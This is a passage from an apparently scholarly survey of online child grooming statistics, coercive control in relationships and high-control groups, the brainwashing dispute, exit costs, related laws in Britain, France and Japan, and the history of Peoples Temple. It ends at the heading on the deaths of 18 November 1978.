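The survey's grooming category is also broad because it includes sexual conversations or image-sharing with an adult at least five years older, even if the young person wanted them. Half of those counted as groomed had reported this. Nearly 80% named an adult they knew offline, often a partner, friend or acquaintance, and 71% named someone aged 18 to 25. Only 18.7% named an adult they knew solely online, which is about 1% of all the young people surveyed (18.7% of 5.4%) and far fewer than the popular picture of internet predators suggests. The true share may be higher, since some of the anonymous senders were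 presumably adult strangers. Only a fifth of the people invited completed the survey, and some recalled events from more than ten years earlier.

Reported rates of grooming in Europe depend heavily on how studies define it. A German study that counted only contact with a groomer at least once a week found a rate of 6.5%. A Spanish study that counted only sexual interaction with an adult, and not requests the child ignored, found 7.2%. In another Spanish study, 12.2% said that an adult had used a fake profile to deceive them and make sexual or intimate requests. Schittenhelm and her co-authors conclude that at least one young person in ten experiences some form of grooming. They base this on most of the reported rates being above 10%, not on a pooled estimate, and most of the studies counted even a single incident.

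Fry and her co-authors calculated averages, but the survey results behind them vary far more than chance would explain. The average for all online sexual exploitation and abuse in the past year is 8.1%, lower than the 12.5% for solicitation alone. The two averages come from different sets of surveys, because only 15 studies had measured at least three kinds of abuse in the same sample.

Repeated surveys are a better guide to change over time. In one series that Schittenhelm and her co-authors cite, the share of young people who had received unwanted sexual approaches from strangers online rose from 19% in 2014 to 30% in 2018 and 47% in 2022.

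### Official reports in 2025

The largest official count comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies and the public in the United States. It received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025, 158% more than the year before, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Enticement means communicating online with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction.

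These figures count reports rather than children, and much of the increase reflects a change in the law. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already had to report abuse images. NCMEC's *The work never stops* records 8,480 company reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC attributes to the new requirement. The totals don't show how much grooming itself increased.

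Police figures in Britain have also risen. *The Internet Investigation Report*, by the public inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA), lists 3,171 offences of sexual communication with a child recorded by police in the first year of a law that took effect in April 2017. By 2024 the annual figure was about 7,000, up 89% in six years, according to data the children's charity NSPCC released that November and The Independent reported. An 89% rise implies a starting figure of about 3,700, so the inquiry's count was probably incomplete.

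NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. That figure concerns imagery and doesn't measure how often anyone uses AI to talk to children.

### What share of contacts lead to harm

There is no sound estimate of the share of an offender's contacts that lead to abuse. To calculate one, researchers would need a representative sample of offenders and a complete list of the children each had approached. They would then have to find out which children replied and which were abused.

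Prosecutions show only part of online grooming. One British man admitted offences against 51 boys, according to the National Crime Agency's *Man admits 96 online sexual offences against 51 young boys* (2020). The agency had evidence that he had approached more than 5,000 children and that as many as 500 had sent him abuse material. The charges therefore covered about 1% of the children he approached, though as many as 10% may have sent material. In a later case, the National Crime Agency's *Man jailed for using social media to acquire indecent images of children* reports 2,405 conversations and nine identified child victims in the UK, but the man may have harmed other children whom investigators never identified.

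Both men came to court because they had harmed many children, so neither can represent offenders in general. Police rarely hear of an adult whose approaches all failed, which makes offenders look more successful than they are. Police also miss victims who never tell anyone, which makes offenders look less successful. Nobody can say which error is larger without knowing the size of each group.

Research samples have the same defect. Joleby's *Technology-assisted child sexual abuse* (2021) drew on 122 Swedish court cases for one study and 98 for another. Court files can show what offenders did and how it affected the children, but contacts that a child ignored seldom reach a court. The European Online Grooming Project interviewed 33 convicted men, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Online Offending Behaviour* (2012). *Online predators still loom charge new research warns*, a summary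 from the European Union's research service CORDIS, reports that many offenders worked through hundreds of children until one responded. Taken literally, that is a response rate below 1%, but it rests on offenders' own accounts.

Chat logs have a further limitation when they come from police interceptions. If an officer was posing as the child, the logs show how the offender behaved but not how a child would have answered. Interception also ends the contact before anyone can learn what it would have led to.

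Surveys of young people avoid some of these faults because they include those who refused. Calvete and her co-authors cite research in which 13.9% to 17.8% of adolescents had received sexual solicitations from adults, and 5.4% to 7.6% had interacted sexually with an adult in response. If both are shares of all the adolescents surveyed, between about 30% and 55% of those solicited had interacted at least once. This is much higher than the partial figures from court cases, but like the AARP survey's figure for multi-level marketing, it is a rate per person rather than per approach.

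In twelve focus groups with 11- to 16-year-olds in the UK, Italy and Belgium, some said they consistently blocked or ignored strangers, while others said they would keep chatting until something seemed suspicious, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *New research summaries of the European Online Grooming Project* (2012). In Germany, the media authority Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) reported that 19% of affected young people had not broken off contact. Of those, 40% said they stayed in contact because they felt appreciated, and 40% because they were curious.

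The number of face-to-face meetings is an especially poor measure of harm. Just over 800 of NCMEC's 1.4 million enticement reports, about one in 1,750, involved an offender who travelled to meet a child. But more than 80,000 involved sextortion, in which someone blackmails a child with sexual images of them, and offenders can do this without meeting the child. When the aim is money, offenders often start making demands as soon as they have an image, without first building much of a relationship. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have killed themselves after such blackmail.

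### Cheap contacts and many victims

An adult who approaches 5,000 children online and harms 1% of them harms 50 children. At 0.1%, the success rate of Latter-day Saint missionaries at strangers' doors, the adult would still harm five. A missionary spends a few minutes on each refusal and then walks to the next house. Online, a refusal takes an offender almost no time or effort, so an offender can harm many children even at a success rate that would exhaust a door-to-door recruiter. The same is true of scams aimed at adults.

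Children may receive approaches from many adults. If each approach has a chance p of leading to abuse, a child who receives k approaches has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of being abused. With p at 0.5% and k at 20, that chance is 9.5%, so nearly one child in ten would be abused even though 199 of every 200 approaches failed. These values of p and k are invented, since nobody has measured either.

The formula also assumes that all children are equally at risk. Suppose instead that nine children in ten always refuse, and that each approach to the remaining child has a 5% chance of success. The average rate per contact is still 0.5%, but now 64% of the vulnerable children are abused, or 6.4% of all children. There are fewer victims, and more of them are abused repeatedly. The two situations call for different kinds of prevention, even though their average rate is the same.

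A low rate also does not mean that children are hard to manipulate. Many contacts end before a relationship forms, so they provide little evidence of what happens once a child trusts the adult.

### Risk and protection

Girls report being groomed more often than boys do. In the American survey, 8.4% of girls and 2.4% of boys reported it. Older teenagers report more of it than younger children, though researchers have studied few children under 11. Schittenhelm and her co-authors also found links between being groomed and risky behaviour online, problematic internet use, poor mental well-being and other kinds of victimisation. In interviews, young people mentioned loneliness, boredom at home, bullying and their parents' separation.

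Most of this evidence comes from surveys that questioned young people only once. An unhappy teenager may be easier to groom, but grooming can also cause unhappiness, and a single survey can't show which came first. *Developmental Trajectories and Outcomes of Online Child Sexual Abuse* (Prijatelj, 2026) therefore reviewed only studies that followed young people over time. One such study, *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*, covered a year and confirmed that older adolescents and girls were more likely to become victims and to remain victims.

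The higher risk for girls can lead people to overlook boys. Calvete and her co-authors cite a study in which 59% of minors did not know that boys could be victims, and one in four thought that groomed children were responsible because they had let themselves be deceived. A child who believes this has a reason to keep quiet. Minors who held more of these beliefs also received more sexual requests from adults, though the study doesn't establish that the beliefs were the cause.

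Teaching children about grooming is easier than changing their loneliness or their parents' separation, and Calvete and her co-authors tested whether it helps. They randomly assigned 856 pupils aged 11 to 17, at five schools in the Basque Country, to one of two computer sessions lasting about 40 minutes. In one, pupils learned about grooming through films and real cases, and wrote advice to someone their own age. The other session taught resilience and did not cover grooming.

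Over the next six months, pupils who had taken the grooming session were less likely to respond sexually when adults solicited them (coefficient −0.16, p = 0.015). They also answered about two more questions correctly on a ten-question knowledge test. Random assignment and an equally long session for the control group make this stronger evidence than most in the field. But only five of the 20 schools approached took part, the pupils reported their own behaviour, and the coefficient can't be converted into a number of children spared abuse.

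A longer programme, Safety.net, has also had good results. It takes 16 hours and covers eight online risks, from cyberbullying to gambling. In *Efficacy of a multi-risk internet prevention program*, 450 pupils aged 11 to 14 who took it improved more than 276 who did not on a combined measure of solicitation by adults and interaction with them. The two programmes have not been compared, so it is unclear whether the extra 15 hours bring a greater benefit.

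Finkelhor and his co-authors recommend teaching online safety within established courses on sex education, bullying and dating violence. Most of the adults in their grooming category were people the victims knew offline, so warnings about strangers would miss much of the problem. They also want young people to learn how to refuse unwanted requests from friends and partners.

Lessons for children also have less effect when offenders can easily contact many children. If a programme halves the share of children who respond, an offender can make up the difference by approaching twice as many. Prevention therefore also has to reduce the number of approaches, but programmes aimed at adults who might offend are rare. Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, interviewed 14 men who had groomed children online and identified three likely routes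 into it: a search for social connection, addictive behaviour, and fantasy or role-play. Each route suggests a point at which someone might seek help before contacting a child, but interviews with 14 men can't show whether offering help would prevent grooming.

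## Coercive control in couples and in groups

Online groomers isolate children in secret. A controlling husband can isolate an adult in plain sight of relatives and neighbours, for decades, often without doing anything the police would treat as a serious crime. Evan Stark, an American sociologist and social worker, described how this works in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. (Rodney Stark, who studied the Unification Church and the Latter-day Saints, is a different person.)

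In Evan Stark's account, the abuser cuts his partner off from her friends, family and money. He monitors where she goes and whom she calls. He makes rules for daily life, such as what she may wear or how long a trip to the shops may take, and punishes her for breaking them. Threats and frequent, often minor, assaults make her take the rules seriously, while spells of kindness give her a reason to hope and try harder. Stark compared her situation to a hostage's and thought the main harm was her loss of freedom. In 2019 he testified at the appeal of Sally Challen, an Englishwoman who had killed her husband. He told the court that coercive control "is designed to subjugate and dominate, not merely to hurt", according to Veteran Feminists of America's *Evan Stark Obit* (2024).

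The police usually looked at one incident at a time. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019), an article on how the idea entered the law, cites research from Northumberland in northern England, where over 96% of domestic abuse calls to the police led to no conviction or punishment. Officers treated each call as a new case, so a man was no more likely to be punished for his fiftieth offence than for his first.

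A pattern of control is also harder to measure than the number of assaults. The Office for National Statistics (2025) estimates that 7.8% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, or 3.8 million, experienced domestic abuse in the year to March 2025. Its survey had recently added questions on controlling behaviour and other abuse. BBC News' *Millions more counted as domestic abuse victims as definition widens* reports that these questions raised the estimated number of people abused since the age of 16 from 10 million to over 12 million. But someone who reports that a partner checked her phone may be describing one quarrel or ten years of surveillance. The charity Women's Aid objected that the new figures left out the impact of abuse and therefore did not capture coercive control. The Office for National Statistics has since published scales intended to help identify different types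 of victim.

### From prison camps to the home

The idea of coercive control came partly from research on prisoners of war. *Bidermans Chart of Coercion Applied to Domestic Violence*, an article on DomesticShelters.org, credits Stark and the writers Ann Jones and Susan Schechter with applying that research to abusive relationships.

The original chart appears in a 1957 paper by the sociologist Albert Biderman, *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*. China had returned 235 American airmen after the Korean War, and about half of them had faced some attempt to extort a false confession. Biderman and his colleagues interviewed the men at length and identified eight methods that captors used to make a prisoner comply. The last column below adds a domestic example of each.

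| Method | In the prison camps | In a controlling relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement | He quarrels with her friends until they stop visiting |
| Monopolising attention | Darkness or bright light, bare surroundings | He calls all day and expects an answer each time |
| Exhaustion | Too little food and sleep | He keeps arguments going most of the night |
| Threats | Death, or never going home | He threatens to take the children |
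| Occasional indulgences | Favours, rewards for partial compliance | He apologises and brings flowers |
| Showing total power | Interrogators take cooperation for granted | He repeats things she wrote in private messages |
| Degradation | Filth, insults, no privacy | He mocks her body or her cooking |
| Trivial demands | Forced writing, minute rules | He inspects how she folds the towels |

Biderman left torture off the chart because he found that pain was neither necessary nor particularly effective. Interrogators who used violence were especially likely to fail, although fear of violence helped interrogators. Forcing a man to stand at attention for many hours worked better, because his own body seemed to cause the pain and he used up his strength fighting himself. A woman who spends her days trying not to break her husband's rules may likewise blame herself when he loses his temper.

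Police and inquisitors had used these methods for centuries. The Chinese interrogators were clumsy at first, but their success rate tripled with experience. Their ideal prisoner would not only sign a confession but also invent detailed crimes, repent of them and thank his captors for his new political convictions. Only a few airmen went through the full treatment, and none of them behaved entirely as the interrogators wanted. Biderman's list of responses includes partial compliance, such as writing a confession but refusing to sign it, or filling it with obvious contradictions.

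A controlling husband can get most of what he wants through compliance alone. His wife doesn't have to believe that dinner should be at six, as long as she serves it then. But a movement that sends its members out to recruit strangers needs them to believe, or at least to act convincingly as if they do when unsupervised.

### The brainwashing dispute

The American journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in the early 1950s as a translation of a Chinese expression. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton then interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communists' programme of political re-education. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described eight themes of an environment that tries to control how people think:

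1. **Milieu control.** The group controls what members read and hear and whom they talk to.
2. **Mystical manipulation.** Leaders stage events that appear spontaneous or part of a higher plan.
3. **Demand for purity.** Members see the world as divided into good and evil and must constantly strive for perfection.
4. **Cult of confession.** Members confess real and imagined faults, often in front of others.
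5. **Sacred science.** The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly also scientific.
6. **Loading the language.** Stock phrases bring discussion to an end.
7. **Doctrine over person.** A member whose experience contradicts the doctrine has to reinterpret the experience.
8. **Dispensing of existence.** The group decides who has a right to exist and who does not.

Several of Lifton's themes fit the Unification Church's workshops, where members told guests what their dreams really meant. But several also fit a strict monastery, and Lifton gave no score above which an environment becomes dangerous. His themes describe what a group does to its members but don't predict how many will change their minds.

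Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied prisoners returned from the Korean War, had interviewed nearly 300 current and former cult members by 1979 and was struck by how similar their stories were. She argued that cults had developed systematic ways to change people's behaviour and beliefs without physical force, often before recruits realised what was happening. If she was right, a recruit's apparent consent meant little, and former members might have grounds to sue. Singer testified as an expert in many such cases.

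In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. An APA board rejected the group's report in May 1987 because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. It did not declare brainwashing false, though Singer's opponents often cite the decision as if the APA had.

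The following year, California's Supreme Court allowed two former members of the Unification Church, David Molko and Tracy Leal, to take a fraud claim to trial. Recruiters had hidden the church's identity from them, and the court reasoned that people can't consent to intense influence if they don't know who is exerting it. A jury hearing such a claim would still face questions about the influence, but it could check whether the recruiters had lied.

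Singer's theory fared worse in *United States v. Fishman* (1990). Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity, which he blamed on the Church of Scientology's influence. The federal court excluded testimony about thought reform from Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe because scientists did not generally accept their view that a group could carry out thought reform without physical coercion. The decision was a serious setback for brainwashing claims in American courts, but it did not establish how much influence such groups have, because the court was deciding only what a jury could hear.

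Much of the scholarly case against Singer came from Barker, Richardson and the psychologist Dick Anthony. Barker pointed out that about nine in ten workshop guests never joined, and that some recruits later left without help. Richardson objected that courts heard brainwashing claims mainly in cases against unpopular religions, where jurors were already inclined to believe them. Anthony, who advised the prosecution in the Fishman case, used the prison research against Singer. He argued that if captors with complete power over their prisoners had produced so little lasting belief, a church whose guests could go home was unlikely to do better.

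Anthony argues persuasively against the idea of an irresistible technique. But unlike a prisoner, who knows that his interrogator is an enemy, a workshop guest thinks she is among friends. Singer and Ofshe argued in 1986 that newer groups could achieve more than the prison camps because they worked on a person's emotions and sense of self. The prison studies can't rule this out, and Singer's interviews can't establish it because they left out the many guests who went home.

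The disagreement was partly about definitions. Barker described mind control as something that makes the decision for its victim, but few of the professionals on Singer's side thought of converts as robots. A workshop that changes one guest's mind in twenty still has an influence, though it would be very hard to detect in the figures without a comparison group of similar people who never went.

### Exit costs

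The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who had studied American communes, thought his colleagues had been too quick to drop the idea of brainwashing. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) he turned from how people join to why they stay, quoting the sociologist Stephen Kent's view that brainwashing is useful for retaining members, not for obtaining them. By this account, people may join for ordinary reasons, such as friendship or curiosity, and only afterwards go through a process that makes leaving painful.

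An exit cost is anything a member would lose by leaving: family, friends, home, income, belief or safety. Suppose a member values staying at S and the life she expects outside at O, and her exit cost is C. She leaves if O − C is greater than S. A group can therefore keep a disappointed member by raising C, even if it no longer persuades her of anything. Zablocki was most interested in psychological exit costs, such as the fear that she will be damned or unable to cope outside. Practical ones can be just as effective. One former member told the Parliament of Victoria's inquiry that a poor education made it very hard to find work outside the family business. After a divorce, this person could get only minimum-wage jobs.

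High turnover is a problem for the theory. More than 60% of those who joined the Unification Church after the workshops Barker studied had left within two years, so leaving can't have been very hard for them. Zablocki can reply that leaving gets harder over time. A recruit of three weeks still has her old friends and perhaps her old job, while a member of ten years may have a spouse and children in the group. If so, members should become less likely to leave the longer they stay.

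That pattern would not prove the theory, because it can also arise when what each member would lose by leaving stays the same. Suppose 100 people join. Half are restless and have a 60% chance of leaving each year, while the other half have a 10% chance. In the first year, 35 of the 100 leave. In the second, about 16 of the remaining 65 leave, or 25%, and in the third the rate falls to 18%. The rate falls because the restless members tend to leave first, even though the group has not tightened its hold on anyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from the time they joined and measure what each stood to lose.

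A study by Stark and Bainbridge comes closer to such a test, because it compares members with different ties. They examined a group that expected the world to end soon and had recruited mostly among relatives. Everton quotes their figures for the share of members who left:

| Member's ties | Left the group |
|---|---|
| Close relatives of the leaders | 14% |
| Related to the leaders' relatives, for example by marriage | 25% |
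| No relatives in the group | About 67% |

These figures strongly suggest that family ties keep people in, but they don't show that brainwashing does, because anyone would find it hard to abandon a brother or a daughter, whatever the group had taught them. The leaders' relatives may also have had more status or more faith than the others. Everton cites a study that found a similar pattern in ordinary voluntary associations, where members on the edge of the group left faster than those at its centre because they had fewer friends inside and more outside.

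Leaving a group can also quickly become easier once some members have left. Everton describes a Seattle church whose founder wanted a racially mixed congregation and began with almost equal numbers of black and white members. A few white members left because they felt like outsiders. The other white members then had fewer friends in the church and more outside it, and within three years fewer than ten remained. A high-demand group that forbids contact with former members prevents some of this, because a member whose best friend has left can see her again only by leaving too.

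Leaving a violent partner can put the victim's life at risk. In *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003), Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by a partner or former partner in 11 American cities with 343 women who had been abused but were still alive. Women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him had about nine times the odds of being killed, compared with women who had neither separated nor had a highly controlling partner. The odds were roughly three times as high for women who had not separated from a highly controlling partner, and also for women who had separated from a less controlling one. The combined figure is about what multiplying these two would give.

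The ninefold estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 25, and relatives or friends had to answer for the women who had died. But the study measured control separately from separation and compared the dead women with other abused women, not with women in general. The finding helps explain why someone might stay with a man she no longer loves or believes. Leaving often doesn't end the abuse. Stark and Hester cite research in which over 90% of women experienced further abuse after separating.

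### Laws for couples

In December 2015, England and Wales became the first jurisdiction with a specific offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. Prosecutors must show that the behaviour was repeated or continuous, that it seriously affected the victim, and that the accused knew or ought to have known it would. The effect is serious if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted daily life. The maximum sentence is five years. Stark and Hester prefer Scotland's 2018 law, under which the victim does not have to prove fear or distress if a reasonable person would have expected the behaviour to cause harm.

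The English offence originally left out former partners and relatives living apart. Parliament added them in 2021, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Reproductive Coercion* (2026). The offence still doesn't cover a religious leader or fellow member who is neither a partner nor a relative of the victim. The Family Survival Trust, a British charity, proposed closing this gap in *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in the Wider Community* (2022). Campaigners' main argument appears in The Guardian's *If my boyfriend did what my pastor did* (2026), which quotes a woman who believes the police could have investigated her pastor's conduct if he had been her boyfriend.

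The government has refused to widen the offence of coercive control. In the Home Office's *Domestic Abuse* (2026), a written answer to a question about extremist groups, cults and gangs, the minister Sarah Jones said that a wider offence would be less clear and create uncertainty for police and prosecutors. She has a point. In a couple, one person usually makes the rules and enforces them, but in a group, one member may make a rule, another may report the person who breaks it, and fifty more may stop speaking to her. It is then unclear who has committed the crime, and whether the fifty are victims too.

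Gladman (2026), in *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults*, reports that the Victorian committee wants the state's law reform commission to review the options for an offence of group-based coercion before the government introduces a bill. The government has until late January 2027 to respond.

### Laws for groups

France has gone further. A 2001 law made it a crime to exploit a person's psychological subjection and lead them into a seriously harmful act or omission. Subjection could result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to impair judgement. In May 2024 parliament added a separate offence of placing or keeping someone in subjection, if this seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful. The basic penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. Prosecutors no longer have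 to show that the accused took advantage of an existing weakness. Because the offence includes "keeping" someone in subjection, it also covers the situation that interested Zablocki, in which someone joined freely and later could not easily leave.

The French offence applies to individuals as well as groups, so courts don't have to decide what a cult is. They may still have to decide which techniques impair judgement, which is close to the question on which the Fishman court found no scientific agreement. Prosecutors have a stronger case when they can prove repeated pressure, such as threats or sleep deprivation.

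Japan acted against the Unification Church without a law on mind control. The education ministry asked for the church's dissolution in October 2023, after a gunman killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe, apparently because of Abe's alleged ties to the church. The case concerned how the church obtained donations. According to JURIST's *Japan district court orders disbandment of controversial Unification Church* (2025), earlier reports had described members pressing poor people to give large sums to free themselves from "ancestral karma". The church said that harm had fallen significantly since 2009, but the district court judge found its reforms insufficient and ordered it dissolved. The Tokyo High Court upheld the order in March 2026, and it took effect immediately.

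On 22 June 2026 Japan's Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Unification Church's last appeal, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*. It was the first time the court had finalised the dissolution of a religious corporation over civil wrongs. Followers can still meet and worship, but the church has lost its legal status as a religious corporation. Its liquidation continues, partly to repay donors, according to Kobe Shimbun's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却* (2026).

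### The religious-freedom objection

Critics fear that governments will use such laws to punish beliefs they dislike. In *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, Massimo Introvigne (2026) calls the ruling rushed and thinly reasoned, and blames it on political pressure and a new reading of the law on religious corporations. He edits Bitter Winter, a magazine that often defends new religious movements. The magazine has also attacked the Victorian committee's term "coercive high-control group" as a vague label for religions the committee disapproves of.

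The Japanese judges considered religious freedom. The High Court weighed the effect on followers and still called dissolution "necessary and inevitable", according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026). That doesn't fully answer the objection, because dissolution also affects believers who never pressed anyone for money.

A Russian case shows what critics fear. In 2004 a Moscow court dissolved the city's community of Jehovah's Witnesses, partly on the ground that it used mind control. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in 2010, noting that mind control had no generally accepted scientific definition and that the Russian courts had not named a single person whose freedom of conscience had been violated by such techniques. In Japan, by contrast, former donors had already won civil judgments against the Unification Church.

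A law against coercive control in groups is easier to defend if it requires an identifiable victim, specific acts and serious harm, as the English offence does for couples. The hardest cases would involve adults who live under severe rules and insist that they are content. A nun may sincerely say that she welcomes obedience, poverty and limited contact with her family, and a frightened member of an abusive group may say the same. To tell them apart, a court will need evidence of what happens to people who disobey or try to leave.

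## Peoples Temple

Jim Jones, a white preacher, and his wife Marceline, a nurse, founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the mid-1950s as a racially integrated church. By 1978 about a thousand of its members had moved to Jonestown, a settlement they had built in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November that year more than 900 people died there, nearly all of them by poison. The FBI recovered eleven trunkloads of papers from the site, so historians can trace what the Temple asked of its members in unusual detail.

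Much of that history comes from *Peoples Temple and Jonestown in the Twenty-First Century* (2022), by the religious studies scholar Rebecca Moore. Two of her sisters died at Jonestown, one of them a senior administrator, and she and her husband manage the main digital archive on the Temple, at San Diego State University. Her book is more sympathetic to the members than *The Assassination of Representative Leo J. Ryan and the Jonestown, Guyana Tragedy* (1979), a House Committee on Foreign Affairs staff report that calls Jones a master of mind control. The committee's investigators interviewed 62 people, but Guyana's government would not let them talk to its officials.

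### From Indianapolis to Guyana

In segregated Indianapolis, the Temple served free meals, ran nursing homes and helped Black families find housing. The mayor put Jones in charge of the city's human rights commission in 1961, and Jones persuaded restaurants to serve Black customers. In 1965 he led followers to Redwood Valley in northern California, partly because he thought it would be safe in a nuclear war. No membership lists survive from the move, and *Who Were the Members* (2020) reports estimates of 40 to 140 people. The Temple bought churches in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 1972, and members began clearing land in Guyana in 1974.

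Older Black members, many of them born in the South, found a familiar style of worship and a promise of lifelong care in the Temple. Young white graduates joined in the late 1960s because they liked its politics, and several of them worked in the local welfare office. Jones preached that socialism was the true Christianity, and later that it had replaced Christianity. About 90% of members in the United States were Black, though most of Jones's inner circle was white.

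The House committee's staff thought many members had come from the ghetto, some of them former addicts or street hustlers. Alternative Considerations of Jonestown and Peoples Temple, the San Diego archive, used the Temple's records of members' earlier jobs and found that most came from the working and professional classes. The job records are better evidence than impressions from interviews.

The Peoples Temple took in grandparents, parents and children together, so a member's strongest ties were often to other members. About four-fifths of the people at Jonestown had relatives there. In Galanter's study of the Unification Church, by contrast, ties outside the group drew people away before they joined.

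### Rising demands

Kilduff and Tracy (1977) interviewed more than a dozen former members for *Inside Peoples Temple*, an exposé in *New West* magazine. The former members' accounts, the House committee's findings and Moore's history show how the Temple's demands grew. Not everyone went through every step, and the order varied.

| Step | What the Temple asked for | What it added to the cost of leaving |
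|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Services two to four nights a week, some lasting until daybreak | Friends outside, whom members had little time to see |
| Donations | Usually 25% of income, plus watches and jewellery | Savings |
| Communal living | A place in a shared house, sometimes in return for a whole salary | Home and income |
| False confessions | Signed admissions of invented crimes, and signed blank pages | Reputation, and possibly a criminal charge |
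| Public punishment | Humiliation and later beatings in front of the congregation | Safety, if the Temple went after people who left |
| Property and children | Deeds to houses, guardianship papers, children living with other members | The means to start again, and perhaps a child |
| Suicide rehearsals | Readiness to die on Jones's order | The trust of everyone nearby, since refusal would look like betrayal |
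| Emigration | A move to a remote settlement in Guyana | Outside help and any easy way out |

Elmer and Deanna Mertle joined Peoples Temple in 1969. He gave up his job as a chemical technician, and they sold their house and moved to Redwood Valley. At first the punishments were only verbal. By 1972 members received about three strokes with a belt, and later as many as 100 with a board. One night the Mertles stood in the congregation while someone hit their 16-year-old daughter 75 times because she had hugged and kissed a woman with a reputation as a lesbian.

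They stayed for more than a year after that. Elmer explained that they had given the Temple all their money and property and had no jobs to go back to. The couple had also believed that the beatings worked, because the people Jones punished thanked him and later testified that they had changed for the better.

The Temple's spokesmen denied all of this. Kilduff and Tracy checked what they could against public records and found that individuals had transferred about 30 pieces of property to the Temple between 1968 and 1976, nearly all as gifts. Edith Roller, a loyal member who died at Jonestown, recorded the punishments in her diary, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from people who had turned against Jones.

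The confessions were useful to Jones even though everyone involved knew they were false. If a member left and criticised him, he could release the critic's signed admission of theft or worse. Jones also had a hold over parents through their children. Grace Stoen, the Temple's head counsellor, left in July 1976 without telling her husband, the Temple's chief lawyer, because she expected him to inform Jones. Her son John ended up in Guyana, and she was still fighting for custody when he died there aged six.

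FoundSF's *Peoples Temple* dates the inner circle's first plan for mass suicide to 1973. In 1975 Jones had members in San Francisco drink wine, despite the Temple's ban on alcohol, and then told them it was poisoned. At Jonestown he declared emergencies known as White Nights, when residents prepared for an attack that never came. Moore estimates that the community rehearsed its own death about half a dozen times.

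By then residents could no longer simply leave. In January and May 1978 the American consul, Richard McCoy, asked elderly residents about their Social Security payments and concluded that they handed the money over voluntarily. But the embassy had sent the Temple most of their names in advance, which gave Jones time to rehearse their answers with them.

### Members, money and votes

Jones and other leaders claimed 16,000 to 20,000 members. Alternative Considerations calls that a believable count of everyone who ever attended, including people who left before their first service ended. Between 4,800 and 5,000 people, including children, were photographed for membership cards. More than 2,000 applied to go to Guyana, and about 1,000 were there at the end. If 20,000 people visited, about a quarter joined and one in twenty emigrated. These are high rates for such large commitments, but many of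 those counted were children whose parents had decided for them.

The Temple was rich for its size. Services in Los Angeles raised $15,000 to $25,000 a weekend, and a mail-order business in anointed photographs and charms brought in over $300,000 a year. Members ran nine homes for the elderly and six for foster children, and gave the profits to the Temple. In 1976 the Temple spent $3 million on the settlement in Guyana. After the deaths, a court-appointed receiver recovered $13 million, much of it from foreign banks. Yet Jonestown's residents lived mostly on the pensions of 199 of them, about $37,000 a month in total. The recovered assets were worth more than 29 years of that income, but Jones left residents in overcrowded housing with worsening food.

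Politicians valued the Temple because it could supply people at short notice. When Rosalynn Carter opened a Democratic office in San Francisco in 1976, the Temple bused in about 600 of the 750 people in the audience. In Mendocino County, which includes Redwood Valley, Jones could control 300 to 400 votes in elections where about 2,500 people voted.

San Francisco's 1975 mayoral election is the most disputed example. Nearly 200 members campaigned for George Moscone in the first round, according to an account on the Cult Education Institute's archived site, and Kilduff and Tracy report that some 150 canvassed for him in the December runoff. He beat John Barbagelata by about 4,000 votes. To provide that margin alone, each of the 150 canvassers would have had to bring out about 27 people who would otherwise have stayed at home. This is possible, but Moscone also had volunteers from a Methodist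 church and a rehabilitation centre. Fandom's *George Moscone* says he won by 12 to 1 in precincts where the Temple worked, but this doesn't show that the canvassing caused the result, because campaigns often send volunteers to places where their candidate is already popular.

The Cult Education Institute's account says that Jones bused in members from Redwood Valley and Los Angeles on the eve of the runoff, and that many of them voted illegally. Barbagelata maintained for the rest of his life that they had voted repeatedly under the names of dead residents. The Temple's eleven buses could each carry up to 80 people when badly overcrowded, so a single trip could have brought in about 880 people, who would have had to vote four or five times each to produce 4,000 votes. Some illegal voting is plausible, but nobody has proved that it decided the election.

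Moscone behaved as if he owed Jones something. He appointed Jones to the city's Housing Authority in late 1976 and then helped make him chairman. Jones did little with the post. Moore cites a study by the archivist Tanya Hollis, who found that the Temple put much less effort into the redevelopment of a largely Black district than into education or drug rehabilitation.

Members achieved more with their labour in Guyana, where the Temple leased 3,852 acres, though Kilduff and Tracy reported 27,000. By the summer of 1976, the 35 or so people living there had cleared a road and planted 100 acres. More than 700 people had arrived by the end of 1977. They built a school, a clinic and a sawmill without pay.

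### The deaths of 18 November 1978

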